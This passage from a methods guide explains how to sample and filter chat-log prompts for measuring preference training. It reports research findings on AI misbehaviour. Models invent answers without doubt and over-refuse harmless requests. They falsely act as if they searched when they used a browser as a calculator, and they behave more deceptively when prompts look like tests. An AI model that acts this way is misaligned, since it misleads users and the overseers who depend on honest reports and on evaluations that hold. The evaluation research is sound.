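The argument for keeping these requests is that users send them anyway, and a made-up answer can do more harm than an unhelpful one. Someone might act on an invented summary of a contract, for example. Preference training can change how often models make up answers, because it teaches them whether people prefer a confident invention or an admission that the model can't answer. Under the *HelpSteer2* rule, a reward model could learn to favor honest replies about internet access. The later skip rules remove most of those examples from the training data. If a developer applied the same rules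 to the test set, the model could start making up answers more often without any change in the measured win rate.

Models could still improve a lot here. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of all wrong answers, to both complete and incomplete questions, expressed no doubt. But the study did not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot show whether training caused this behavior or had already reduced it.

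A mixed average does not measure honesty about limits well either. If 20% of the prompts are unanswerable, a model that wins 65% of comparisons on answerable prompts and 50% on unanswerable ones has the same overall win rate, 62%, as a model that wins 57.5% and 80%. The first model is better at carrying out requests, and the second is better at handling those it cannot carry out. Reporting a separate win rate for each type of prompt would show this difference.

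Some replies that admit a task is impossible are more helpful than others. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, such a reply could earn the top score for helpfulness if it gave useful context and explained why the task was impossible. For example, a model that says it cannot open a link and offers to summarize pasted text helps the user more than one that only refuses.

Keeping only impossible requests would introduce another bias, since a model could do well by always claiming that it could not help. The evaluator should add similar requests that the model can carry out, such as a prompt that contains both a link and the full article. A model that preference training has made too cautious will refuse some of these as well. The HelpSteer3 annotators had a checkbox for unwarranted refusals, which a test could also use.

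### Why an old filter goes out of date

The flag for impossible tasks described what the answering models might have lacked, so it does not fit every later model. The agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* include DR Tulu, which can search the web and open pages, and Tongyi DeepResearch, which can also run Python and read files. These agents can handle a request to read a linked page, which a text-only model could not open. They still cannot read a file that the user never attached.

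The same applies to information about dates and events. A developer can put today's date in a model's instructions, and a model with newer training data may know who won the most medals in 2024. An evaluator who kept using the 2024 filter would leave out many requests that current systems can handle, and could miss some effects of preference training, such as whether a model searches before answering or invents an answer.

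Answerable requests can also become unanswerable. A web page may have disappeared since the user sent the link. Questions about "yesterday" or "the latest version" change meaning when asked again years later. The ShareGPT conversations that NVIDIA used ended in April 2023, and the WildChat conversations in April 2024. A model with web access might correctly describe today's latest version while the judge grades against the one from 2023. Giving both the model and the judge the original date would clarify the question, but web searches could still return newer information unless the evaluator also supplied pages from that time.

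If the preference-trained model can search the web and its SFT version cannot, the win rate reflects the effect of web search as well as the training. The evaluator should give both versions the same tools and label each prompt as answerable or unanswerable with those tools. A company choosing between two finished products would instead want each to use its own tools, and might count a request as unanswerable only if neither product could carry it out.

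The filter is much easier to update if the evaluator labels each deleted prompt with the reason it was removed, such as "needs web access" or "needs an image tool". When a new model has web access, for example, the evaluator can restore only the prompts with that label. Without the labels, someone must review all the deleted prompts again for every new model.

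## Prosa: what filtering a chat log does to the result

Developers who turn a chat log into a test set usually remove repeated, very short, easy or unclear prompts as well as unanswerable ones, and every deletion changes the population that the result describes. Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) report in *Prosa* how many conversations remained after each filtering step. Their test set, also called Prosa, consists of real chats in Brazilian Portuguese from WildChat. They used it to rank 16 finished models and did not compare any model before and after preference training, but the same filters would affect that comparison too.

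### From 3.2 million conversations to 981

| Step | What the team removed | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat's non-toxic release | | 3.2 million |
| Base filter | Other languages and countries, extra chats from one IP address, long exchanges, redacted text | 3,889 |
| Length limits | Under 50 or over 8,192 tokens | 2,537 |
| Deduplication | Near-copies of other conversations | 2,097 |
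| Difficulty filter | Tasks that both of two models rated easy or very easy | 1,420 |
| Topic filter | Conversations that fit no topic category | 1,399 |
| Clarity filter | Conversations without a clear request to evaluate | 1,355 |
| Random sample | 355 conversations chosen by chance | 1,000 |
| Criteria filter | Conversations with no usable scoring criteria | 981 |

The base filter sets the target population by selecting Portuguese conversations from Brazil. Its other rules exclude part of that population. The team kept one conversation per IP address, allowed at most five exchanges, and dropped any conversation with a placeholder for personal information. The last rule probably removed many requests to edit letters and résumés, as with GPT-4's test prompts. The paper gives one count for all the rules together, so it's unclear how many Brazilian conversations the exclusion rules removed.

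The length limits removed more than a third of what remained. They apply to the whole conversation, so a short question could stay in the test set if the original model had answered it at length. Whether such a limit makes sense depends on the purpose. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) dropped WildChat transcripts of under 400 characters because very short prompts tend to produce simple, generic behavior. That suited its search for unexpected behavior, but the same limit would remove many quick questions from a test of everyday usefulness.

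For the difficulty filter, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B rated each task from very easy to very hard. A task stayed if at least one model rated it medium or harder. The filter had a similar aim to Arena-Hard's selection of hard prompts, since easy tasks often fail to show differences between models. GPT-4.1 alone then assigned topics and looked for unclear requests. This clarity filter is narrower than HelpSteer3's skip rules, so a clear request with a missing attachment could have passed it.

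Unlike these filters, random sampling gave each of the 1,355 remaining conversations the same chance of selection, so it makes the result less precise but doesn't favor any kind of request. Before the sampling, the filters had excluded 65% of the 3,889 conversations. The excluded share of all Brazilian conversations in the log must be higher.

### How Prosa scores and ranks models

GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria per conversation, on average, after seeing answers from three strong models. A judge model checked every answer against the criteria for that conversation. A model's score is the percentage of all criteria that its answers met, so conversations with more criteria count for more.

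The team removed 35% of the 12,920 criteria after seeing the results. They dropped those that all 16 models met, those that no model met, and those that the two best models failed but the worst one met. They also dropped criteria on which a judge changed its verdict when it repeated the evaluation. Three judges from different companies scored the models in each of these ways:

| Scoring method | Models given the same rank, for the two judges that agreed least | Points between first and last |
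|---|---|---|
| One overall grade per answer | 7 of 16 | 33.5 |
| All criteria | 14 of 16 | 33.3 |
| Criteria left after filtering | 16 of 16 | 48.9 |

Separate criteria made the ranking less dependent on the judge. This does not show that the ranking matches users' preferences, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues left a comparison with human judgments for later work. GPT-5.2 came first with 88.6 points, but it had also written the criteria and one of the reference answers. All three judges used those criteria, so their agreement can't rule out an advantage for GPT-5.2.

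Filtering widens the spread mostly through arithmetic. A criterion that every model meets adds equally to every score, so removing it widens the gaps between scores. If the 16 models had performed equally on all the deleted criteria, the spread would have grown from 33.3 to 33.3 / 0.65 ≈ 51 points, slightly more than it did. The margin of error grows by about the same proportion, so the wider spread does not make the ranking much more certain.

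Removing easy prompts can inflate the effect of preference training in the same way. Suppose training raises the win rate from 50% to 65% on the 68% of conversations that passed Prosa's difficulty filter and makes no difference on the rest. The effect is then 15 points on the filtered test but only about 10 points on all the conversations.

### How excluded prompts could reverse the result

This calculation is a case of a formula that Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, uses to relate a filtered test to its target population. If W is the share of prompts that the filter excluded, then

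difference on the target = (1 − W) × difference on kept prompts + W × difference on excluded prompts

The formula is again the weighted average over strata, with the kept and excluded prompts as the two strata. It holds for any measure that averages over prompts, including an ordinary win rate, but it is not exact for a length-controlled win rate, because adding prompts also changes the regression used to adjust for length.

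The two models are equally good on the target population when the right-hand side is zero. Solving for the excluded prompts gives the reversal point:

difference on excluded prompts = −((1 − W) / W) × difference on kept prompts

Suppose the trained model wins 60% of comparisons with its SFT version on the kept prompts, and the filter excluded 30% of all prompts. The difference on the kept prompts is 60 − 50 = 10 points, so the reversal point is −(0.7 / 0.3) × 10 ≈ −23 points. The SFT version would be better overall only if the trained model won fewer than about 50 − 23 = 27% of comparisons on the excluded prompts.

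The next table repeats the calculation for other excluded shares. The last column covers every possible result on the excluded prompts, from losing all the comparisons to winning them all.

| Excluded share | Win rate on excluded prompts that would reverse the conclusion | Possible overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 54–64% |
| 20% | Below 10% | 48–68% |
| 30% | Below 27% | 42–72% |
| 50% | Below 40% | 30–80% |
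| 65%, as in Prosa | Below 45% | 21–86% |

A win rate below 27% would be surprising if the filter had removed only greetings, but more plausible if the excluded prompts were about a subject that the trained model had learned to refuse. With 65% excluded, even a modest disadvantage on those prompts would be enough to reverse the overall result. Li also proved that when a filter excludes more than half the prompts, even a 100% win rate on the kept ones cannot establish which model is better overall without some assumption about the rest.

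Filtering may reverse results much less often than it could. Li examined ten benchmarks for knowledge graphs, recommendation and search, and found that at least seven excluded 20% or more of the population they came from. For one of them, which tests relations between word meanings, Li recovered the excluded items and compared the models again. One of the 15 comparisons reversed, and only under one of two common measures. These benchmarks are too different from chat logs to show how often a filter reverses a result about preference training. An evaluator can check for a reversal more directly by judging a random sample of the excluded prompts. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a win rate of 27% from 50%.

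### Why reweighting the kept prompts is not enough

If a filter has reduced the share of cooking questions from 10% to 5%, an evaluator can restore the topic's share by counting each remaining cooking question twice. But if the filter selected for difficulty, the remaining questions are the harder ones, and doubling their weight doesn't measure how the models handle the easy ones. If a fixed rule has removed every prompt of some kind, reweighting can't restore that kind at all.

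The chat log itself can have gaps of this sort. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations but only 3.5% of Copilot's. Reweighting could roughly correct that difference. But in about 5% of Copilot conversations at the start of the study, users asked for help getting to a particular website, which WildChat users almost never did. No weighting of WildChat prompts could show how well a model handles those requests.

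Even when some prompts of each kind remain, reweighting assumes that the effect is the same for kept and excluded prompts of the same kind. A researcher cannot confirm this from the kept prompts alone.

### Fixed rules and models' votes

How a filter affects a comparison also depends on what decides whether a prompt stays:

| Kind of filter | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Properties of the logged conversation | Prosa's length limits |
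| Models' votes | Whether a panel of models can solve the task | Removing questions that most of the panel answered correctly |
| Tested model's own answers | Whether the answer to be scored passes a check | Dropping refusals |

When a fixed rule selects the prompts, every model is tested on the same ones, and none of the models influences the selection. The result may still describe a narrow population, but the evaluator can state the rule and calculate the share of prompts it excludes.

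Filtering by model votes can also lower the scores of the models that vote. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Li proved that under such a rule, a model's own vote can never raise its score if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The vote matters only when the other models leave a question one correct answer short of removal. In that case, a correct answer removes the question, so the model gets no credit for it, while a wrong answer keeps the question in and counts against the model.

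Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from published results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a voting model lost 4.07 points with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96. On MMLU, it lost 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. Part of the penalty remained when the scored answers were not the ones used in the vote. With 8 models on the panel, a voting model lost 1.24 points on reworded versions of the programming tasks. When half the panel came from one model family, non-voting models in that family lost 0.66 points.

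A penalty of this size could be mistaken for an effect of preference training. If the SFT version were on a small panel and the preference-trained version were not, the filter would lower the SFT version's score and make preference training look more useful than it was. Leaving both versions and closely related models off the panel avoids this.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B rated the difficulty of Prosa's tasks but did not vote by solving them, so Li's proof does not apply to Prosa's difficulty filter. But both models also appear in the ranking. If a model tends to rate the tasks it handles well as easy, the filter could still remove some of that model's best tasks.

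The criteria filter depended on how the 16 ranked models performed, and the team froze the resulting list for testing new models. The list excludes criteria that all 16 models met or all 16 failed, so a new model's score doesn't depend on whether it meets them. This matters for preference training because an SFT version of a small model might fail basic requirements that all 16 finished models met. If preference training fixed those failures, the score would not show it.

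Choosing prompts by one model's failures causes a similar problem. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for messages that had drawn harmful social behavior from ChatGPT, such as flattery or claims to have feelings. They kept 322 of 3.2 million messages in their original form. To avoid a test that was hard only for ChatGPT, they also had three newer models answer these messages and added every kind of violation they found to the list of checks. This broadened the checks, but the set still excluded original messages that would draw harmful behavior only from another company's model.

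### Filters on the tested model's own answers

Filtering prompts by the answers under evaluation is the riskiest choice for a before-and-after comparison, because training can change which prompts are kept. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, gave four open models 15,000 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They removed answers with phrases that suggested a refusal, such as "as an AI" or "I don't have", and kept 11,515 questions, or 76.8%. The questions they dropped were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations.

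This made sense for comparing the models' substantive answers with people's. But a phrase such as "I don't have" can also begin a useful answer, as when a model says it has no favorite film and then recommends three. Each model ended up with the same number of questions, which suggests that a matching answer from any one model removed the question for all four.

A hypothetical test with 100 prompts shows how such a filter affects a measurement of preference training. Both versions of the model answer 80 of the prompts, and each wins half of those comparisons. On the other 20, one version declines and the other answers, and the judge prefers the answer 16 times.

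| Change caused by training | Win rate on all 100 prompts | Win rate after dropping refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The model stops declining the 20 prompts | 56% | 50% |
| The model starts declining the 20 prompts | 44% | 50% |

The filtered test shows no effect in either case, although training made the model more useful in one and less useful in the other.

Dropping refusals separately for each version can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose the SFT version answers only the easier 80 of 100 prompts, with an average grade of 8 out of 10. The trained version does equally well on those and also answers the 20 harder ones, with an average grade of 6. Its overall average is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, which is lower than the SFT version's 8.

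Preference training can change refusals by much more than this example assumes. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran DPO on two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, using the general-purpose UltraFeedback pairs. Across three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points for one version and 24 for the other. Preference training can also change how often models refuse harmless requests. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models trained to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. DPO lowered their refusal rate on harmless requests to 11%, while they still refused every harmful one.

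The bias is likely to be smaller on ordinary chats. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three finished models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat. If a filter removed 4.3% of prompts and the trained model won 60% of comparisons on the rest, its overall win rate would be at least about 57%. The risk of bias is greater with sensitive subjects, models that refuse often, or a phrase list that also matches responses that aren't refusals.

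Small details of the filter can also affect the result. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) studied how three models responded to prompts about Americans and North Koreans. All the refusals came from Llama 3.1. In one of the two datasets, it refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Twenty of the refusals about North Koreans contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, and a search for the straight one missed them. This reduced the apparent ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Even if preference training changed only the wording of a model's refusals, a filter like this could remove different prompts before and after training.

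Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate next to the score and separately counting answers that start with a disclaimer but then help. For a preference test, the evaluator should also keep the refused prompts and let the judge compare the refusal with the other answer. The win rate then includes the change in refusals, and the two refusal rates show how large that change was.

### What deduplication removes

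Chat logs contain many automated requests. A program may send the same instructions thousands of times with a different film title or list of ingredients at the end. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters, and found that 39% of WildChat conversations were templated. The most common template, used in about 200,000 conversations, was a set of instructions to act as a playful chatbot called Zexy in a gaming group. A test set of 1,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat would contain about 63 copies of those instructions.

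Other researchers have also found repeated templates in chat logs. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that one template appeared in 81,196 WildChat conversations. Removing near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), software sorted user prompts into 20 topic groups, two of which contained many examples of the same template.

Keeping one conversation per IP address removes only some of these copies, because the number of addresses in WildChat surged along with the automated requests. Prosa still found 440 near-duplicates after applying that rule. It compared conversations by meaning and removed pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90. Karvonen and colleagues instead grouped prompts by their first 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. Like OpenAI's rule for InstructGPT's prompts, this method misses templates that begin with the part that changes.

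Both methods also change how common each request is, as did the removal of overly common prompts from GPT-4's test set. Suppose training raises the win rate to 70% on ordinary requests but leaves it at 50% on templated ones. If 39% of requests are templated, as in WildChat, the overall win rate is 0.61 × 70 + 0.39 × 50 ≈ 62%. Once deduplication removes almost all the templated requests, it is close to 70%. The higher figure is more relevant to a company whose customers type their own messages, and the lower one to a service that also handles automated traffic.

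An evaluator who wants the original frequencies can keep one prompt from each group and weight it by the number of conversations in the group. This works because each removed prompt still has a close copy in the test set, which isn't true of prompts that a rule has removed completely. But one prompt would represent 200,000 conversations in the largest group, so using several prompts from each large group would give a more reliable estimate. Reporting results for automated templates separately would also keep them from obscuring the results for people's own requests.

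## How to choose the test prompts: a worked design

This example uses an invented assistant, Marlow, from a company that sells office software to small businesses. Marlow drafts emails, edits documents that customers upload and writes spreadsheet formulas, but it can't search the web. The company has just run DPO on an SFT version of Marlow and wants to measure the effect. All the figures about Marlow are invented too, but the same decisions arise with a real assistant.

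### Start from the claim

The company wants to claim that Marlow's customers prefer the new version, that the training also helps with other people's requests, and that the model has lost no skills. Each claim needs its own test set. A high win rate on customers' prompts could come from learning what these customers ask, so it is weak evidence about anyone else's requests. It is also weak evidence about skills, because a judge may not notice a wrong number in a well-written answer.

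The choice of opponent also depends on the claim. The design below uses the SFT version as the opponent to measure the effect of DPO. To decide whether to release the new version, the company would also need to compare it with last year's Marlow, which customers currently use.

### Name the target population

For the first claim, the company defines its target population as requests that paying customers typed in English in July and August 2026, with every customer counting equally. The result will not cover automated requests, other languages or the company's own staff.

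The company picks customers at random and then one request from each, so that every customer has equal weight. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead sampled ChatGPT messages at random, so someone who sent 100 messages counted 100 times as much as someone who sent one. That suited their aim of predicting how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave across all its traffic.

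Taking one request per customer also makes each prompt more informative, because one person's requests tend to resemble one another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for prompts that come in clusters:

effective number of prompts = number of prompts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here, m is the number of prompts per customer and ρ is the correlation between results for the same customer. With ten prompts from each of 50 customers and a correlation of 0.1, the 500 prompts give about as much information as 263 independent ones.

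The DPO pairs used requests from before July 1, so every test prompt dates from that day or later. Customers may reuse an old template, so the company also leaves out the accounts that supplied training prompts. These are only 5% of all accounts, but removing them would noticeably change the population if they included most of the heavy users.

A two-month window will miss questions about year-end bookkeeping, but older prompts may be less like the ones the new version will receive. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and found that rates of misbehavior often varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. They suggested that the most recent traffic might have given better predictions, although changes to the models' standing instructions could explain some of the variation.

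The company should not build this test from complaints, even though they are easy to find. OpenAI found that conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behavior. Such conversations help developers find faults, but a win rate on them would not measure performance in ordinary use.

### Label the strata

Two people sort 2,000 randomly chosen requests by kind, without seeing either version's answers. With a sample this size, the margin of error for a kind that makes up 5.5% of requests is about one percentage point. The last column below shows the 95% margin of error on each stratum's win rate if the company tests 500 random prompts.

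| Stratum | Share | Prompts in a random 500 | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and letters | 34% | 170 | ±7.5 |
| Editing an uploaded document | 22% | 110 | ±9.3 |
| Questions about business and software | 16% | 80 | ±11 |
| Spreadsheet formulas | 12% | 60 | ±13 |
| Marketing ideas | 10.5% | 52 | ±14 |
| Contracts | 5.5% | 28 | ±19 |

The labelers also mark requests that Marlow cannot carry out with its tools, such as a question about a competitor's current prices. These make up 8% of the sample. The company keeps them, tells the judge which tools Marlow has, and reports their share and win rate separately.

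Uploaded documents need more work, because the company must store each file with its prompt and remove private details from both. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attachments because their system could not process them. Doing the same for Marlow would remove a whole stratum, which makes up 22% of prompts. If the new version then won 60% of comparisons on the remaining 78%, it would lose overall only if it won less than about 15% on the missing prompts. That is unlikely, but the company would have no evidence about one of Marlow's main uses.

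### How many prompts the test needs

For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error with n independent prompts is approximately

1.96 × √(0.25 / n) = 0.98 / √n

With 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50% is about 4.4 points. A measured win rate of 55% would therefore be clearly above 50%, but 53% would not. If the true win rate is 55%, a test of this size will give a result clearly above 50% only about 60% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 780 prompts.

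The contract stratum, which has the same 5.5% share as Arena's expert prompts, has a much larger margin. If the new version won 60% of the 28 contract comparisons, the true win rate could be from about 41% to 79%. A margin of 5 points requires (0.98 / 0.05)² ≈ 385 contract prompts. To get that many from a random sample, the company would have to draw about 385 / 0.055 = 7,000 prompts.

Oversampling needs far fewer prompts. The U.S. Census Bureau's *SIPP WP 196* describes it as a way to get more precise figures for a subgroup by including more of its members than a proportional sample would. The company picks 385 contract prompts and 472 from the other strata, 857 in total.

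Contracts now make up 45% of the test set, so a simple average would give them far too much influence. As ReStore, a website on research methods, explains, a survey that samples groups disproportionately needs weights to give an unbiased overall estimate. Suppose the new version wins 40% of comparisons on contracts and 62% on everything else. The simple average is 52%, but restoring the true shares gives

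0.055 × 40 + 0.945 × 62 ≈ 61%

The weighted win rate has a margin of about 4.3 points. With 857 random prompts the margin would have been 3.3, so the company gives up some overall precision to learn much more about contracts. In this example, it finds that DPO made the contract answers worse, which it could not have seen from the overall win rate alone. Getting a margin of 5 points in each of the six strata would take 6 × 385 = 2,310 prompts.

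Adding new prompts helps more than generating more answers to the same prompts. If each version answers 500 prompts twice and the two results for a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 comparisons give about as much information as 667 independent ones. The company must also say whether its figures count prompts or answers. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a problem on four of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, so readers could not tell what share of the answers were harmful.

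### Choose tests for lost skills

Testing the third claim requires capability benchmarks. The company first reads a sample of the DPO pairs to see which skills the training could affect. Customers use Marlow for invoices, formulas and detailed instructions, so the company chooses benchmarks for mathematics, coding and instruction following. It adds questions about supplied documents because customers often upload documents.

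One benchmark per skill is not enough. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained a version of Llama for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. These are the scores of the original 70-billion-parameter model and the seventh chat version:

| Benchmark | Skill | Llama | Chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 95.1 | 92.3 | −2.8 |
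| MATH | Mathematics | 68.0 | 50.5 | −17.5 |
| HumanEval | Coding | 80.5 | 77.4 | −3.1 |
| MBPP | Coding | 86.0 | 66.6 | −19.4 |

Someone who ran only GSM8K and HumanEval would have reported small losses. The training included SFT, so the table does not isolate the effect of preference training. The size of each drop may also depend on the test format, since the MBPP prompts contained solved examples and the HumanEval prompts did not. Whatever caused the drops, the second benchmark for each skill reveals a problem that needs investigating.

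The company should report each score separately, because an average of three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark would give mathematics three-quarters of the weight. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested the effect of such repetition by adding copies of benchmarks to a large collection. With equal weights, the copies moved models an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. A method that gives similar benchmarks less weight reduced this to 0.63. Lin and Lin also show why a benchmark's difficulty has to suit the model. Strong models score near the top of MATH-500, while weak ones score near zero on AIME.

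No test can prove that a model has lost nothing, so the company decides in advance that a loss of two points on a benchmark would matter. Both versions answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If exactly one version is correct on 10% of the questions, the margin on the change in score is about

1.96 × √(0.10 / n)

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is 2 points. Treating the scores as independent would make it about 3.5 points if both versions were 80% accurate. Even with a 2-point margin, the company can rule out a 2-point loss only if the measured score stays the same or rises. HumanEval is much smaller and has a margin of 4.8 points, so the score would have to rise by almost 3 points to rule out the same loss.

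### Test other people's requests

For the second claim, the company takes 500 prompts from WildChat. Half are requests of a kind Marlow's customers also send, such as emails, and half are of a kind they rarely send, such as fiction. The first half tests whether the gain extends to other people, and the second whether it extends to other tasks. Each half has a margin of error of about 6.2 points. The opponent, the judge and the judge's instructions are the same as in the customer test.

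Meta's twelfth chat version shows the danger of relying on one source of prompts. Nie and colleagues report that its reward-model win rate against the previous version was 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and contractors. In a week-long experiment with randomly chosen users, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the model had overfitted to user traffic, but a figure caption suggests that each kind of traffic had its own reward model, which may explain part of the gap.

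This is also a reason not to judge Marlow with a reward model from earlier training. Such models can go out of date, too. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 56% to 58% in later batches.

The company should not draw strong conclusions from a small difference between the two chat tests. If the win rate is 60% on customers' prompts and 55% on WildChat prompts, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.2 points, so the training may have helped both groups equally.

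### Run both versions on the same terms

Both versions receive the same prompts, earlier messages, uploaded files and date. They also get the same standing instructions, tools, length limit and randomness settings. The judge sees the two answers in random order.

In longer conversations, last year's Marlow wrote the earlier replies, and their style may suit one version better than the other. When Meta had annotators chat with two models at once, it avoided this problem by continuing the conversation after each turn with one of the two answers chosen at random, regardless of which the annotator preferred. The Marlow test cannot do this because it uses logged conversations, so the company reports the win rate on first messages separately.

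Before either version answers, the company fixes its exclusion rules and its rules for scoring:

- Remove requests from staff accounts and automated tests.
- Replace names and account numbers with invented ones.
- Keep greetings, refusals and unanswerable requests.
- Count an empty answer as a loss, or as a tie if both answers are empty.

The company tries these rules on 50 practice prompts, which it then discards. If someone later finds a mistake in the rules, the company can correct it, but it should report the results under both the original and the corrected rules.

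Williams and colleagues' work shows why the dates of such changes matter. They registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved their method and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but before they looked at the results. Later, they found two errors in the figures they had used for comparison. Correcting these made their method look less impressive, and they stopped describing one of its successes as a confirmed prediction. The paper gives the results at all three stages, so readers can judge the effect of each change for themselves.

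### What OpenAI learned from replaying its traffic

Williams and colleagues' study is one of the most detailed public accounts of an evaluation that an AI laboratory built from its own traffic. They cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about using a tool. After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the real ones. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

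A company could measure preferences in much the same way, by having two models continue each conversation and asking a judge to compare the replies.

The replayed traffic predicted changes better than prompts that OpenAI had selected because they made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the right direction for 12 and the selected prompts for seven. But the replay was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Its prediction was closer to the real rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior.

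The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so that the prompts matched its real traffic exactly. Most of the large errors remained, which showed that they came mainly from differences between the test system and the live product, not from the older prompts. If the two systems had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For Marlow, a carefully chosen sample can still mislead if the test runs with different tools or settings from the product.

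The study also left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API, and Temporary Chats, so its results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic. It simulated one reply at a time and could not show how users would respond. Most importantly for Marlow, it measured misbehavior, so its accuracy may not carry over to win rates.

### Measure the distance from the target

The company can also check numerically how far a test set is from its target. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, do this for difficulty. For most benchmarks, they had 12 models answer each question up to 32 times. They then estimated the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, using

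P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

with an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice questions. After rescaling the difficulties to run from 0 to 1, they calculated how far the questions would have to move, on average, to match a target distribution. For example, suppose a test has questions at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the target has them at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The moves are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so the mismatch is 0.3.

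Ten of the 25 benchmarks that Sun and colleagues studied had a mismatch of at least 0.10, including MATH-500 at 0.164 and IFEval at 0.159. These figures measure mismatch against a target with questions spread evenly over the whole range of difficulty, which they recommend only when the evaluator has no better target. IFEval could therefore match the difficulty of Marlow's requests better or worse than 0.159 suggests.

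They also proved a limit on how much a mismatch can distort a comparison:

distortion ≤ L × mismatch

L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. If L is 20 points over the full scale, a mismatch of 0.159 can change the measured gap by at most about 3.2 points. The company would have to estimate L. To estimate difficulty, it would also need a standard of success for each request, which is easy to define for a formula but hard for an apology to a customer.

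A related measure is the widest range of difficulty that contains no questions, which is 0.165 for HumanEval. If DPO damaged the model's coding only within that range, the HumanEval score might not change, however many times the company ran the test.

Kaur instead compared the text of prompts from two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure of similarity used the words in the prompts, and the other used a neural network's representation of their meaning. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another but only about 0.06 to the real queries.

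This is good evidence that the two benchmarks do not represent ordinary chat. As Kaur points out, they could still resemble the requests of people trying to misuse a model, as their designers intended. The low similarity to real queries is also less surprising than it looks, because ordinary requests vary so much. Measuring how similar real queries are to one another would provide a useful baseline.

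To find out whether preference training affects the two sets of prompts differently, the company would have to judge answers to both. Neither kind of distance measures this. Contract questions and chemistry questions can have identical difficulty distributions even if the training affects them differently, and two requests with very different wording can benefit equally. Distances are more useful as a warning that requests have changed, so if September's requests look much less like the test set than August's did, the company should label a new sample and check whether the shares have changed.

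### Privacy, realism and reproducibility

Marlow's customers did not write their requests for publication. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying information automatically, and published only aggregate results. Marlow can follow the same rules, and it should also check whether its customers' permission covers sending their text to outside labelers or to another company's model for judging.

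Asking permission changes the population, because customers with confidential contracts may be more likely to refuse. The company should add "who allow this use of their data" to its description of the target. It could also pay a few of the customers who refuse to supply requests they are willing to share, and test those separately.

Invented prompts would avoid most of the privacy problem, but models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, rewrote 371 role-playing prompts to sound more like real use. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points and refusals rose by 13. Some of this change may have occurred because the rewriting also changed the task. In one example, the original prompt told the model to play an employee spreading rumors about a colleague, while in the rewrite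 a user asked for advice on doing so. A model might refuse the second request even if it did not recognize the first as a test.

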